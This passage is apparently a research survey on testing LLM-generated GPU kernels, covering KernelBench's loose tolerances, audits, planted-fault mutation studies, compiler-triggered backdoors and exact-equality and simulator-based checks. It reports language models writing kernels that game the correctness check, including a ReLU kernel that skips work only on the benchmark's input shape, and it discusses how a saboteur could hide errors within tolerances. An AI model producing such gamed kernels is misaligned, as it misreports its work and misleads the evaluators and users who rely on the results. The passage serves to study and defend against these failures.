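KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. For each, a language model receives a PyTorch program and writes a replacement meant to be faster. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed shape and compares the outputs with PyTorch's allclose, which combines atol and rtol the same way assert_close does. Many of the problems draw their inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so the kernel never receives a negative input.

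The original check set both tolerances to 0.01. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports that a later version reduced them to 0.0001 for fp32. They are still 0.01 for fp16 and bf16, so atol for those types is 1,000 times PyTorch's default.

Developers also use this kind of check as the reward when they train models to write kernels. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that such training teaches a model to write kernels that pass the check, whether or not they are correct.

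### A softmax that almost any small number satisfies

One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. With so many probabilities in each row, the average correct output is only about 0.0000025. The bf16 tolerance is about 4,000 times larger, so a kernel passes if it returns zeros or almost anything else between −0.01 and 0.01.

In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal reported in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that two kernels in their own results had passed this way. One applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, so a typical output was 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. The benchmark scored the kernel as correct and 1.74 times faster than the baseline, and the researchers considered it their best result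 for two days.

The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. The researchers investigated only because a speedup that large is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory speed. The benchmark's check for cheating looks for calls to library functions, so it missed both kernels, which made no such calls. Both came from ordinary sampling, with no training to pass the test.

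Agarwal and colleagues then looked for other problems that a tensor of zeros would pass. They found four among the first 60:

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in fp32 (0.0001) | Zeros pass in bf16 (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | yes | yes |
| Minimum over a dimension | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

This is the most extreme case of a fixed atol's weakness on small outputs. The tighter fp32 tolerance would have caught the softmax computed in pieces, whose outputs were several times larger than 0.0001, but it would still have accepted zeros.

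The researchers propose measuring the error relative to the size of the whole tensor, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and checking known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They say any one of these would catch both kernels. That seems too strong, because the kernel that worked in pieces apparently filled its whole output and would pass the second check. The relative error check also allows an overall error of 2%, so a kernel that made every output 1.9% too large would pass it.

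### Shortcuts that are correct on the test inputs

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If a test's inputs contain no negative numbers, a kernel can return its input untouched and match the reference exactly, so it would pass even with a tolerance of zero.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written such a kernel, with a reported speedup of 374 times. The kernel returned its input unchanged if the tensor had the exact dimensions that KernelBench uses, and ran a proper ReLU on any other shape. It would therefore have passed tests on other shapes, and only negative numbers in the original shape expose the shortcut. Of the gamed kernels described here, this one most resembles a backdoor, because it skips the work only when an explicit condition is met.

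Zhang and colleagues added three versions of each problem's inputs, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and set the fp32 tolerance to 0.001. They tested kernels from seven language models. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on one of the four input sets. Of these 35 problems, 26 consisted of a single operation. More failures occurred on the negated inputs than on any other set.

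Some of the failures were honest mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times larger.

Under the full protocol, GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of this came from letting PyTorch use the faster TF32 format in the comparison, so the drop is not good evidence that many of GPT-5.5's fast kernels were wrong.

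A total of 453 kernels passed the new tests and still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the code, and both flagged the same six kernels. A manual check showed that two of these were legitimate and four were not.

One of the four kernels computed a hinge loss, the average of a simple penalty over a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. It wrongly matched each target value to a row instead of a column. Because the test data are random and the result is an average over about a billion entries, the wrong and correct results typically differ by only about 0.00001. On real data, where rows and columns mean different things, the error could be large.

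The count of four remaining wrong kernels is probably too low. One reviewing model alone flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within the tolerance.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. Shah and Shrestha name it and a similar system, CUDA-L1, as cases where kernels exploited the evaluation program. The tricks included reusing an output buffer, returning a tensor whose values the program had not yet calculated, and taking advantage of an input that never changed.

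These tricks have little to do with rounding. For instance, a kernel that does nothing can match the reference perfectly if a reused buffer still contains a correct answer. The evaluation program has to prevent this by clearing the memory and changing the inputs between runs.

Two later audits tested kernels that Sakana's archive listed as correct, and their results differ widely. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 single-operation kernels, and all failed at least one check, mostly because they were written only for fp32. Apart from precision failures, 43 (20%) failed, including 37 that could not handle other shapes. Only one returned wrong values on ordinary inputs.

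In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 227 Sakana kernels, one for each problem, on five random inputs with an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, and 95 (42%) failed. The sample included harder problems, and they also counted kernels that would not load or start in their setup as failures, so 42% is not the rate of wrong numerical results. The failures do show that kernels labeled "correct" in the archive did not reliably pass in another test environment.

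### Audits of kernels that had already passed

The Sakana kernels were part of a larger set of 838 kernels from three public collections. Of these, 548 passed the test on the five random inputs. Li and colleagues then ran those 548 on other fp32 inputs, such as very large, very small and mostly zero values, and 136 (25%) failed.

Another 362 failed only in fp16 or bf16. Nearly all of these would not run in the smaller format, which is a fault only if they were supposed to. Adding the two groups gives a failure rate of 91%, but that figure is a poor measure of numerical errors.

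More random inputs of the same kind hardly helped. Five inputs found 177 faulty kernels among the 838, and 32 found 179. One implementation defined a CUDA kernel but called only standard PyTorch layers, so it passed without running its custom code.

Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 kernels from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of training examples for language models. The collection records a speedup for each kernel, which the researchers took as a sign that the kernel had passed the original system's test. Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which apply to these kernels. The checks cover unusual values, other shapes and formats, repeated runs, and the precision of running sums. They found that 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check.

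The researchers emphasise a smaller figure, the 39.5% of kernels (1,043) with a fault that does not depend on any tolerance, such as giving different bits on repeated runs. When the verifier put NaN or infinity into the input, 868 of these kernels returned an ordinary number where PyTorch would have returned NaN or infinity. Without this check, the count falls to 229 kernels (8.7%).

How serious the 39.5% is depends on what users expect. A NaN in training is often a sign that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides that sign. Shah and Shrestha reasonably argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should behave like the original, but a kernel can fail this check and still be accurate on every finite input.

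In the same audit, 13.8% of the kernels to which the check applied kept a running sum in fp16 where the reference used fp32. This result is more relevant to hidden rounding errors, and the change can easily pass for an ordinary optimisation.

Shah and Shrestha also examined by hand 31 kernels that the standard test accepted but their verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be clearly broken and eight to be wrong only under a strict enough tolerance. The other seven were outside the scope of the audit. This suggests most of the disagreements are real, though the sample is small and the researchers were judging their own verifier.

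### Faults planted to measure the test

Du and colleagues planted faults in kernels so that they could count how many a test missed. Audits of finished kernels cannot provide this count, because nobody knows the total number of faults. The team took correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and used fixed rules to make 10,303 mutants, copies that each contain one small error. A rule might change a plus to a minus, skip the last step of a loop or remove a barrier that synchronizes threads.

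They counted a mutant only if they had found a valid input that made it fail, which left 7,384. KernelBench's five inputs, with the original tolerance of 0.01, missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. The rates varied greatly between types of fault:

| Type of fault | Mutants | Missed | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | 23% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | 9% |
| Changed meaning, such as a missing ReLU | 858 | 14.9% | 10% |
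| Boundaries | 1,735 | 22.9% | 32% |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | 9% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | 17% |

The test was far more likely to miss precision faults than any other kind, but they made up only a sixth of the misses because there were few of them. Most of the missed precision faults came from a single rule, which stores the result in fp16 before returning it. The test missed 169 of the 183 mutants from this rule, which is unsurprising because fp16 rounding errors are far smaller than the 1% relative tolerance.

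Boundary faults caused the most misses. If a kernel leaves out the last of several hundred positive terms, the sum can change by less than 1%, which is within the test's tolerance, so the kernel passes. The same kernel fails on an input whose last term is much larger than the others.

Li and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller experiment of the same kind. Tests with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01 missed 77 (12.5%) of 616 mutants known to differ from the original. Specially structured values exposed 69 of those 77.

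Du and colleagues excluded 869 mutants from both rates because no input had exposed them. Some are harmless, but others may contain errors too small to exceed the tolerance on any input. A saboteur would aim for this kind of error, so 16.9% could be far too low for deliberate faults. The rules also produce mistakes in simple kernels that look accidental, and they do not cover code that uses tensor cores. The preprint is unfinished in places and gives the number of rules as both 120 and 124, but this hardly affects the rates.

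Testing a whole network can also miss faults. In 48 complete networks, the standard inputs missed at least 17.3% of the faults known to be detectable. Faults near the start of a network were more likely to go unnoticed than faults near the end. In VGG-19, an image classifier made of a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the mutants passed, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which has normalisation layers and branches. Both figures may include harmless mutants.

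The test is meaningless for two other networks because the reference's fp32 output differs from its float64 output by more than the tolerance. A kernel could therefore fail for being more accurate than the reference.

### How much is due to the tolerance

Three of these studies allow a comparison between tightening the tolerance and changing the rest of the test. Du and colleagues ran the KernelBench-Verified tests on their mutants and found that detection rose by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 points from the added inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. Li and colleagues compared the two changes on 668 kernels that earlier tests had flagged. Shah and Shrestha applied the newer tolerances to the 1,487 kernels that the old KernelBench check had accepted and their verifier had rejected.

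| Study | Change in fp32 tolerance | Found by the tighter tolerance | Found by other inputs or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.001 | 4.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Li and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 51 kernels | 552 kernels |
| Shah and Shrestha | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 224 kernels | 1,263 kernels |

The tolerance accounts for about half of the improvement in the first study, 8% in the second and 15% in the third. These shares differ mainly because the studies count different things as failures. Many kernels in the second study failed because they did not support fp16 or bf16, and many in the third failed because they lost a NaN. No fp32 tolerance can detect either problem. In the first study, Du and colleagues counted only planted faults that change the output on valid inputs, so their result is the best guide to numerical errors.

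The detection rate also depends on the inputs. Du and colleagues chose two inputs for each problem to catch the known mutants, and detected 98.0% of them with the tolerance still at 0.01. They detected 94.8% of the mutants they had not used to choose the inputs. KernelBench's five random inputs detected 83.1%.

Harsher inputs are useful only up to a point, because they also increase the rounding error of correct kernels. Multiplying the inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail on a sum of 4,096 positive and negative terms. Du and colleagues also rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer from its published description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

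Tightening the tolerance has a similar drawback. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the extra failures to correct kernels that add long sums in a different order. They estimate that this produces an error of 0.00012 for a million terms, slightly above the stricter tolerance.

That estimate uses a unit roundoff twice the true value for fp32. With the right value, the error is 0.00006, which is within the tolerance, so some of the rejected kernels may have had real precision faults. However, the accumulated error from several long sums in a row could still exceed the tolerance.

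### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Research has shown that attackers can exploit rounding differences directly, as well as use them to hide a fault. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied deep-learning compilers, which turn a model into faster code for a particular chip. These compilers merge and reorder operations, so the compiled model rounds differently from the original.

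The researchers first measured this effect on three ordinary image classifiers, using PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime on a CPU and a GPU. The largest output differences ranged from about 10^-12 to 10^-6, and the predicted label stayed the same for all 100 inputs tested on each model. These differences are within PyTorch's default fp32 tolerance.

They then prepared models that looked harmless before compilation and had a backdoor afterwards. They did not modify the compilers. The attack worked on six models, three compilers and two hardware platforms:

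| | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the trigger | attack succeeds no more often than chance | attack succeeds 100% of the time |
| Ordinary inputs | normal predictions | the same predictions in 100% of cases |
| Four backdoor detectors | found nothing | |

The attacker in this study controls the model, not the compiler or its kernels. The compiled program could behave maliciously even if every operation in it were correct within any reasonable tolerance, and a kernel test would then find no error. Backdoor scans therefore need to cover the compiled version that users will run as well as the original model.

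Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, their term for input patterns that make the compiled model's prediction differ from the original's. The search began with inputs for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny rounding difference could change which was higher. The results show that agreement on 100 random inputs is weak evidence of agreement on inputs that someone has searched for. They are not evidence that anyone had tampered with the models.

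### fast16 and the search for real sabotage

Sabotage of calculations is much older than this research. In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, disclosed malware called fast16 that dates from about 2005. It altered the code of other programs in memory as they ran, to corrupt their calculations. Claims about its intended targets and purpose are inferences.

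The altered instructions existed only in the memory of an infected computer, so tests of the source code would not have examined them. The source code and the program file on disk could both be correct. A test run on the infected computer might also miss the changes, since malware that altered the reference and the tested program in the same way would leave their results in agreement. Repeating the calculation on a separate, clean computer would be a better check.

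None of the studies discussed here reports a confirmed case of someone deliberately planting a numerical error in an open-source machine-learning kernel. The wrong kernels in the benchmark audits came from language models producing code for a score. The faults in vLLM and Liger-Kernel got past those libraries' tests, but nothing suggests that they were intentional.

This is weak evidence that no such case exists. The benchmark audits tested generated kernels, not people's contributions to widely used libraries. Shi searched the histories of 11 such libraries for changes in test tolerances, not for sabotage. Even a developer who found and fixed a planted error would probably record it as a bug, because the numbers alone cannot show whether the error was deliberate.

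## Tests that require exact equality

A test that requires a kernel to match its reference bit for bit leaves no tolerance in which to hide an error. However, correct kernels usually fail such a test because they round at different points than the reference does. A tester can prevent these false alarms by choosing inputs that never need rounding, making the kernel and the reference add in the same order, or simulating the hardware's rounding exactly.

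### Inputs whose sums are exact

The fp32 format can represent every integer up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. If all the inputs are integers and no partial sum exceeds this limit, every addition is exact and the order of the additions doesn't change the result.

Suppose a test fills two bf16 matrices with random integers from −2 to 2, and each output element is a sum of 4,096 products. No product exceeds 4 in magnitude, so no partial sum exceeds 16,384, and fp32 represents every integer in that range exactly. Every correct kernel with an fp32 accumulator therefore gets the same integer, even if it splits the sum among cores, truncates or uses atomic additions. Only the final store to bf16 can round. The sums are typically around 128 in magnitude, and bf16 can represent every integer up to 256, so about 95% of the outputs need no rounding. For the rest, every correct kernel rounds the same integer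 by the same rule, so the test can still require equality.

Requiring exact equality catches faults that a tolerance hides, such as a kernel that leaves out the last term of a long sum. With random integers from −2 to 2, the last product is nonzero 64% of the time, and leaving it out then makes the sum wrong. Reading one wrong element makes the sum wrong about as often.

A bf16 store can hide a small scale error. If a kernel makes every result 0.1% too large, 200 becomes 200.2, which rounds back to 200. The error shows up in sums above 256. For example, 257 lies halfway between the bf16 numbers 256 and 258, and the tie rule rounds it to 256. With any increase that fp32 can represent, it rounds to 258 instead. About one output in 90 is a tie that should round down, so a test with a few thousand outputs would almost certainly detect a scale error of one part in a million. PyTorch's default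 relative tolerance for bf16 is 1.6%, which would accept 258 in place of 256. A truncating store gets a similar number of outputs wrong, because it rounds down the ties that should round up.

The range of the integers determines which accumulators the test can rule out. The table is for a kernel that adds 4,096 terms one after another.

| Input values | Typical size of the sum | Kernel with a bf16 accumulator | Kernel with an fp16 accumulator |
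|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 43 | passes | passes |
| −2 to 2 | 128 | wrong on up to 9% of outputs | passes |
| 1 and 2 only | 9,200 | wrong on nearly all outputs | wrong on nearly all outputs |
| −255 to 255 | 1.4 million | wrong on nearly all outputs | overflows |

An fp16 accumulator passes an exact-equality test with integer inputs from −2 to 2 because fp16 represents every integer up to 2,048, and the sums almost never get that large. With inputs of 1 and 2, the same accumulator returns about 7,500 when the correct sum is about 9,200. Integers from −255 to 255 use all eight significand bits of bf16. Their sums could exceed the range in which fp32 represents every integer, but only at 12 times their typical size.

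On an H100, an exact-equality test can distinguish the two ways of multiplying FP8 matrices. The native FP8 instruction has a 13-bit accumulator, which starts to lose odd integers once the running sum reaches 16,384. FP8 inputs from 1 to 16 give sums of around 300,000, which fp32 still represents exactly but the native instruction gets wrong. Whether that failure is a false alarm depends on the accumulator precision the kernel's specification requires.

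No addition on these integer inputs has to round, so the test cannot show how a kernel rounds. A kernel that reduces fp32 inputs to TF32 passes, since TF32 also represents every integer up to 2,048. One that converts bf16 inputs to FP8 passes with integers from −2 to 2, but would fail with integers up to 255. The method works well for matrix products, convolutions and scattered additions. It is much less useful for softmax and normalisation, where exponentials, roots and divisions rarely give exact results. It also misses faults that appear only on non-integers, so a tester still needs ordinary random inputs.

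### Kernels with a fixed order

Two programs can also agree exactly on ordinary data if they round at the same points. The weakest exact-equality requirement is run-to-run determinism, which means a kernel returns the same bits whenever it receives the same inputs.

Avoiding atomic additions is usually enough to make a kernel give identical results on every run. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of five cores summing 100 numbers, 20 per core. One core can then add the five partial sums in a fixed order, or a lock can make the cores add their results in turn. Avoiding atomic additions usually slows a kernel only slightly, but the standard Triton versions of FlashAttention's backward pass do it by recalculating some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

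Batch invariance is stricter because it requires a row to produce the same bits however many other rows the kernel processes with it. An RMSNorm kernel can achieve this by giving each row to one core. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn, and the order of addition within a row stays the same. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores sit idle, so a kernel written for speed would split each row across cores, which changes that order. A batch-invariant kernel has to leave those cores idle or use the same split at every batch size.

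The same choice applies to a batch-invariant matrix product, because it cannot switch to split-K when the batch is small. An attention kernel can cut the stored sequence into fixed-length pieces of, for example, 256 positions, instead of adjusting the length to the number of free cores.

In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a task that took 26 seconds with vLLM's default kernels took 42 seconds with deterministic ones, or 62% longer. The deterministic version gave the same answer every time. LMSYS built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, another program for serving models.

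Later research tries to avoid this overhead. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels need new implementations and slow down the whole workload, even if only some requests need reproducible answers. Processing each request alone would also remove the variation, but a server could then handle far fewer requests. They instead propose generating text speculatively and then verifying it.

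A team could use deterministic kernels only for testing and keep the faster ones in production. The tests would then not cover the code that users run, and could miss a fault in the faster kernels.

### Repeatable but wrong

A test that compares a kernel only with itself can show that its results are repeatable, but it cannot detect a consistent bias. For example, a kernel that multiplies every result by 1.01 can return the same bits on every run and at every batch size.

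Such a test can still reveal other faults, and it needs no reference. If a kernel contains no atomic additions and its output changes between identical runs, two threads may be racing to write to the same location, or the kernel may be reading uninitialised memory. Comparing a row's output when run alone with its output in a larger batch can expose a fault that depends on batch size, such as Anthropic's top-k bug, if the test includes an affected size. This comparison needs a tolerance unless the kernel is batch-invariant.

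### Refactors that must reproduce the old bits

A refactor changes how code is organised without changing what it computes. If a contributor calls a change a pure refactor, a reviewer can require the new kernel to reproduce the old kernel's output bit for bit on the same inputs, GPU and compiler version. This test should use ordinary random numbers, because small integers would hide a change in rounding.

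A bitwise comparison is much more sensitive than a test with a tolerance. If a bf16 kernel adds 0.00001 to each of a million outputs between 1 and 2 before rounding, it passes PyTorch's default test, but a bitwise comparison would find about 1,300 differences. An extra intermediate rounding or a shorter accumulator usually changes many more outputs.

The old kernel must be repeatable, which the reviewer can check by running it several times. Even then, an honest refactor can change some bits. A compiler may fuse a multiplication and an addition in one version of the code and keep them separate in the other. Switching to a different programming interface can also change them. Khattak and Mikaitis found that on the H100, one interface adds TF32 products four at a time and another adds eight.

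Saved outputs from an older GPU are not a safe substitute for running both versions, because unchanged source code can produce different bits on a newer GPU. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a matrix instruction that used the tensor cores on NVIDIA's Volta chips. On the later Ampere chips, the same instruction runs as a series of fused multiply-adds on the ordinary floating-point units, which round differently.

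If the output bits change, the contributor should either restore them or explain why they changed. This makes it harder to hide a precision change among hundreds of renamed variables. Reviewers can check a large contribution more easily if the refactoring comes first, with identical output, and any change to the arithmetic follows in a separate, short commit.

A reviewer can skip the numerical comparison if the old and new kernels compile to identical instructions and run with the same settings, because they will then agree on every input. Khattak and Mikaitis used NVIDIA's cuobjdump tool to see which instructions their compiled programs contained. If the instructions or settings differ, the comparison covers only the inputs in the test and can miss a fault that only rare inputs trigger. A refactor that passes also keeps any faults the old kernel had.

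### How test vectors reveal a tensor core's arithmetic

A new kernel often has no older version to match. The tester can then try to calculate the exact bits a correct kernel should return, which requires knowing how the tensor core rounds. NVIDIA does not publish these details, but researchers can infer them from the results of carefully chosen inputs, called test vectors.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of such tests and a simulator that reproduces the results on a CPU. One test measures the width of the accumulator by having the tensor core add three products: 1, −1 and 2^-c. The exact answer is 2^-c. The hardware first aligns all three products with the largest, so a sufficiently small third product is shifted past the accumulator's last bit and the answer becomes 0. On Ampere chips such as the A100, this happens at 2^-25 but not at 2^-24, so the accumulator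 keeps 24 bits after the binary point.

Badash and colleagues used another vector to determine how the hardware rounds, replacing the third product with three quarters of 2^-24. Rounding to nearest would have given 2^-24, but the hardware returned 0, so it truncates.

Badash and colleagues used further tests to find out which products the hardware adds together. They set the products in one group to large positive and negative values that cancel, and made every other product tiny. They then repeated the calculation with zeros in place of the large values. If the hardware adds the group by itself, the large values cancel before any tiny products are added, and the two results match. Otherwise, some of the tiny products are lost when the hardware aligns them with the large ones, and the results differ. By trying every possible group, they confirmed that Ampere chips add eight products at a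 time and the H100's generation adds 16.

Valpey and colleagues generate test vectors automatically with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints. They write two possible hardware designs as formulas and use the solver to find an input on which the designs give different answers. They then run that input on the GPU to see which answer it returns.

Their work shows that tensor cores truncate each term before adding, whereas earlier descriptions said that the hardware rounds toward zero. The results can differ when the terms have opposite signs. For 1 − 2^-30, rounding the exact answer toward zero gives the largest fp32 number below 1, but a tensor core drops the 2^-30 before subtracting and returns 1, which is too large. Truncation therefore consistently biases results toward zero when all the terms have the same sign, but with mixed signs the error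 can go either way.

### How closely the models match real chips

Test vectors can reveal only the features that someone thought to test. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore built a model from test vectors, compared it with the GPU on random inputs, and investigated every mismatch. On fp16 inputs between −128 and 128, the model based on test vectors alone gave the wrong bits 22.5% of the time for the V100, 15.5% for the A100 and 13% for the H100. An older V100 model by Hickmann and Bradford was wrong 55.4% of the time.

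One cause was that tensor cores do not normalise products before adding them, which is why the V100 treated 1.5 × 1.5 differently from 1 × 2.25. Another feature affected only extremely small bf16 and TF32 products, and Khattak and Mikaitis found it after a user of their software reported a mismatch. Without this feature, their model of the A100 was wrong only 0.006% of the time on one set of very small inputs and never wrong on another.

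The final models matched 11 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the B200, on every random input. Most of these comparisons used 10 million inputs, and one bf16 comparison used 100 million.

Khattak and colleagues applied the same method to AMD's matrix units and found that each generation rounds differently. The MI100 rounds once per block of products. For fp16, the MI210 and MI250 add products in pairs and round after each addition. The MI300 series truncates the products as it aligns them, rounds down when it aligns their sum with the running total, and rounds the final result to nearest. Rounding down could bias results toward negative numbers, but it usually affects bits too small to matter.

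The MI300 model needed four rounds of correction. At one stage it matched the hardware on a million inputs in every 16-bit and TF32 comparison, but the next stage produced one mismatch in 1.25 million fp16 inputs. The final version had no mismatches in 10 million inputs for each of these formats and 20 million for FP8. Khattak and colleagues calculate a 99.9999% probability that fewer than about 1.4 fp16 inputs in a million would give a mismatch.

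That is strong evidence about a single instruction, but a large matrix product uses the instruction billions of times. If each instruction handles 16 terms, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion of these short sums, and a mismatch rate just under the limit would produce almost 6,000 errors. The true rate on ordinary data is probably far lower, because the random inputs covered the whole range of exponents, which makes unusual cases more common.

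Badash and colleagues report that Hawkeye matched the GPU on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. They also say it replicates 4,096 × 4,096 products perfectly, but their detailed results for that size give only running times.

One of Hawkeye's examples shows why a model of the chip is not enough. Hawkeye reports that the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 returns 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Its model predicts 0 for both chips, because 0.001 is lost when it is aligned with 65,504. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that the two chips behave identically for fp16. The A100 result probably came from a kernel that added the terms in a different order.

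### Using a simulator to test a kernel

To predict every bit of a kernel's output, a tester needs to know the kernel's tile sizes, splits and final additions, and also needs a model of the tensor core. Khattak and Mikaitis don't try to match any of the matrix-multiplication programs in NVIDIA's library, because the library has many and chooses among them according to the matrices' shape and format. Badash and colleagues leave attention and convolution to future work.

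The tester can read the order of operations from the source of the kernel under test, but the simulation will then repeat any bad choices in that source. If the kernel stores partial sums in bf16, the simulator will too, and the outputs will match. This test can detect a compiler error or a program that does not correspond to its source. To detect a harmful choice in the source, the tester has to take the order and precision from an independent specification.

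The strongest use of a simulator may be to check a computer that someone has tampered with. Repeating a calculation on a clean machine can expose malware such as fast16, but a machine with a different GPU would normally return different bits anyway. A simulator lets a clean CPU reproduce what the original GPU should have returned. Badash and colleagues designed Hawkeye for a similar purpose, to let an auditor check that a cloud company ran the model it promised. They warn that a dishonest company could otherwise pass off harmful changes as ordinary differences between GPUs.

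Simulation is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye takes between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, depending on the format and the chip it simulates. An A100 could do the same multiplication in under half a millisecond at its peak rate, about 100,000 times faster. In MATLAB, Khattak and colleagues needed about 13 minutes per million test inputs.

A test could instead simulate a random sample of the outputs. At Hawkeye's speed of about three microseconds per output element, 10,000 elements would take 0.03 seconds. That is enough to find a bias that affects every element, though it would probably miss a fault confined to one corner of the matrix.

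Each new generation of hardware also needs a new model. Khattak and colleagues had no access to AMD's newest architecture, CDNA 4, so they could not test it. A model for the H100 gives the wrong bits for native FP8 products on a B200. Differences between generations can be large enough to affect results. Valpey and colleagues cite a Fourier transform program whose average relative error fell by 34%, from 1.5% to about 1%, when it moved from Volta's tensor cores to Ampere's.

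Exact equality also restricts future improvements. If a team requires every new kernel to return the same bits as an A100, it cannot use the H100's tensor cores in the normal way, because they round at different points. Even on one chip, a fixed summation order rules out split-K for small batches and new tile sizes that might be faster. A team can allow such a change by recording new expected bits, but it then needs another way to decide whether those bits are acceptable.

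## Error bounds computed for each input

A team that allows a new kernel to round differently from the old one must decide how large a difference to accept. A fixed atol and rtol apply the same tolerances to every input, although a correct kernel's error can vary twentyfold with the data. A test can instead calculate the tolerance from each input.

With a float64 reference, the difference |o − v| between the kernel's output o and the float64 value v is almost entirely the kernel's own error. The developer still has to decide how large that error may be.

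### Twice the error of a baseline

The tests for FlashAttention-3 take their allowance from a second program. Hugging Face's *test_flash_attn.py*, a copy of the test code, runs ordinary PyTorch attention twice on each input, once in higher precision (out_ref) and once in the kernel's own format (out_pt). It then requires

max|out − out_ref| ≤ 2·max|out_pt − out_ref| + fwd_atol.

The factor is 3 when the kernel caps the attention scores, and the gradients must meet the same kind of limit. An input that is numerically hard for the kernel is usually hard for the PyTorch version too, so the limit adapts to the data. The test also prints the largest and average errors of both programs, so a developer can see how close the kernel came to the limit.

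The last term prevents false alarms when the baseline happens to be almost exact:

fwd_atol = 2·max|(out_ref + 0.3 − 0.3) − out_ref|.

For small bf16 outputs, the extra term is about 0.002, because bf16 numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are that far apart. The test draws its inputs from a normal distribution, so with 4,096 positions and no masking, a typical output is only about 0.026. The extra term alone allows a 7.5% error in such an output.

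Both sides of the rule are maxima over the whole tensor, so the baseline's worst element sets the allowance for all the others. A less accurate baseline also makes the test more lenient, so someone could loosen it by editing the PyTorch baseline, without changing any number that looks like a tolerance. GitVerse's *test transformers*, a copy of PyTorch's own attention tests, has a similar rule that compares a high-precision and a low-precision reference and applies a "fudge factor".

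Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, objects that a tolerance copied from one program's measured error is circular, since any less accurate program fails and any more accurate one passes. FlashAttention's factor of 2 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Veit proposes deriving tolerances from the number format, the operation's sensitivity to error and the accuracy that users need. This is sound advice, but such a derivation can easily go wrong. Veit's own example sets a relative tolerance of 0.1% for bf16 attention against an fp32 reference, but if the kernel stores its output in bf16, the final rounding alone can cause an error of 0.39%.

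### Scaled residuals

LAPACK, the standard library of linear-algebra routines for CPUs, has long used a different kind of test. Anderson, Dongarra and Ostrouchov (1994), in *Installation Guide for LAPACK*, already described the design of its test programs. One basic routine factors a matrix A into two triangular matrices, L and U. LAPACK's *DGET01* (2006) multiplies them back together and calculates

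norm(L·U − A) / (N·norm(A)·EPS),

where N is the size of the matrix and EPS is the machine's relative precision. The result, called a scaled residual, measures the error in units of what rounding could plausibly cause. For tridiagonal matrices, where each element of L·U is a sum of only a few products, LAPACK's *dgtt01.f* (2023) leaves out the N.

A routine passes if the ratio is below a fixed threshold. LAPACK uses 16 in its tests of matrix multiplication, and a test log on GitHub shows a threshold of 20 for one group of eigenvalue routines. With a threshold of 20, a routine could pass with a residual of up to 0.24% of norm(A) for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in single precision.

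The method also works for systems of equations. Debian's *dtpt03.f* substitutes the computed solution x back into the equation and divides the residual by norm(A)·norm(x)·EPS. It needs no reference solution, which is useful when A is nearly singular, because two correct solvers can then return very different values of x that both satisfy the equation closely.

Some LAPACK solvers return an error bound along with the answer. A test for these solvers (Code Climate has a copy) checks that the true error is within the returned bound. For problems that are not too ill-conditioned, it also requires the bound to be at most max(√N, 10)·EPS, so that a solver can't pass by returning an enormous bound.

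A norm summarises the whole matrix in one number, so a scaled residual can miss a large relative error in a small element. Softmax and attention also have no equation that a test could check by substituting in the complete answer.

### Scaling the tolerance to the largest output

AWS replaces each element's own magnitude with the largest magnitude in the expected tensor and requires

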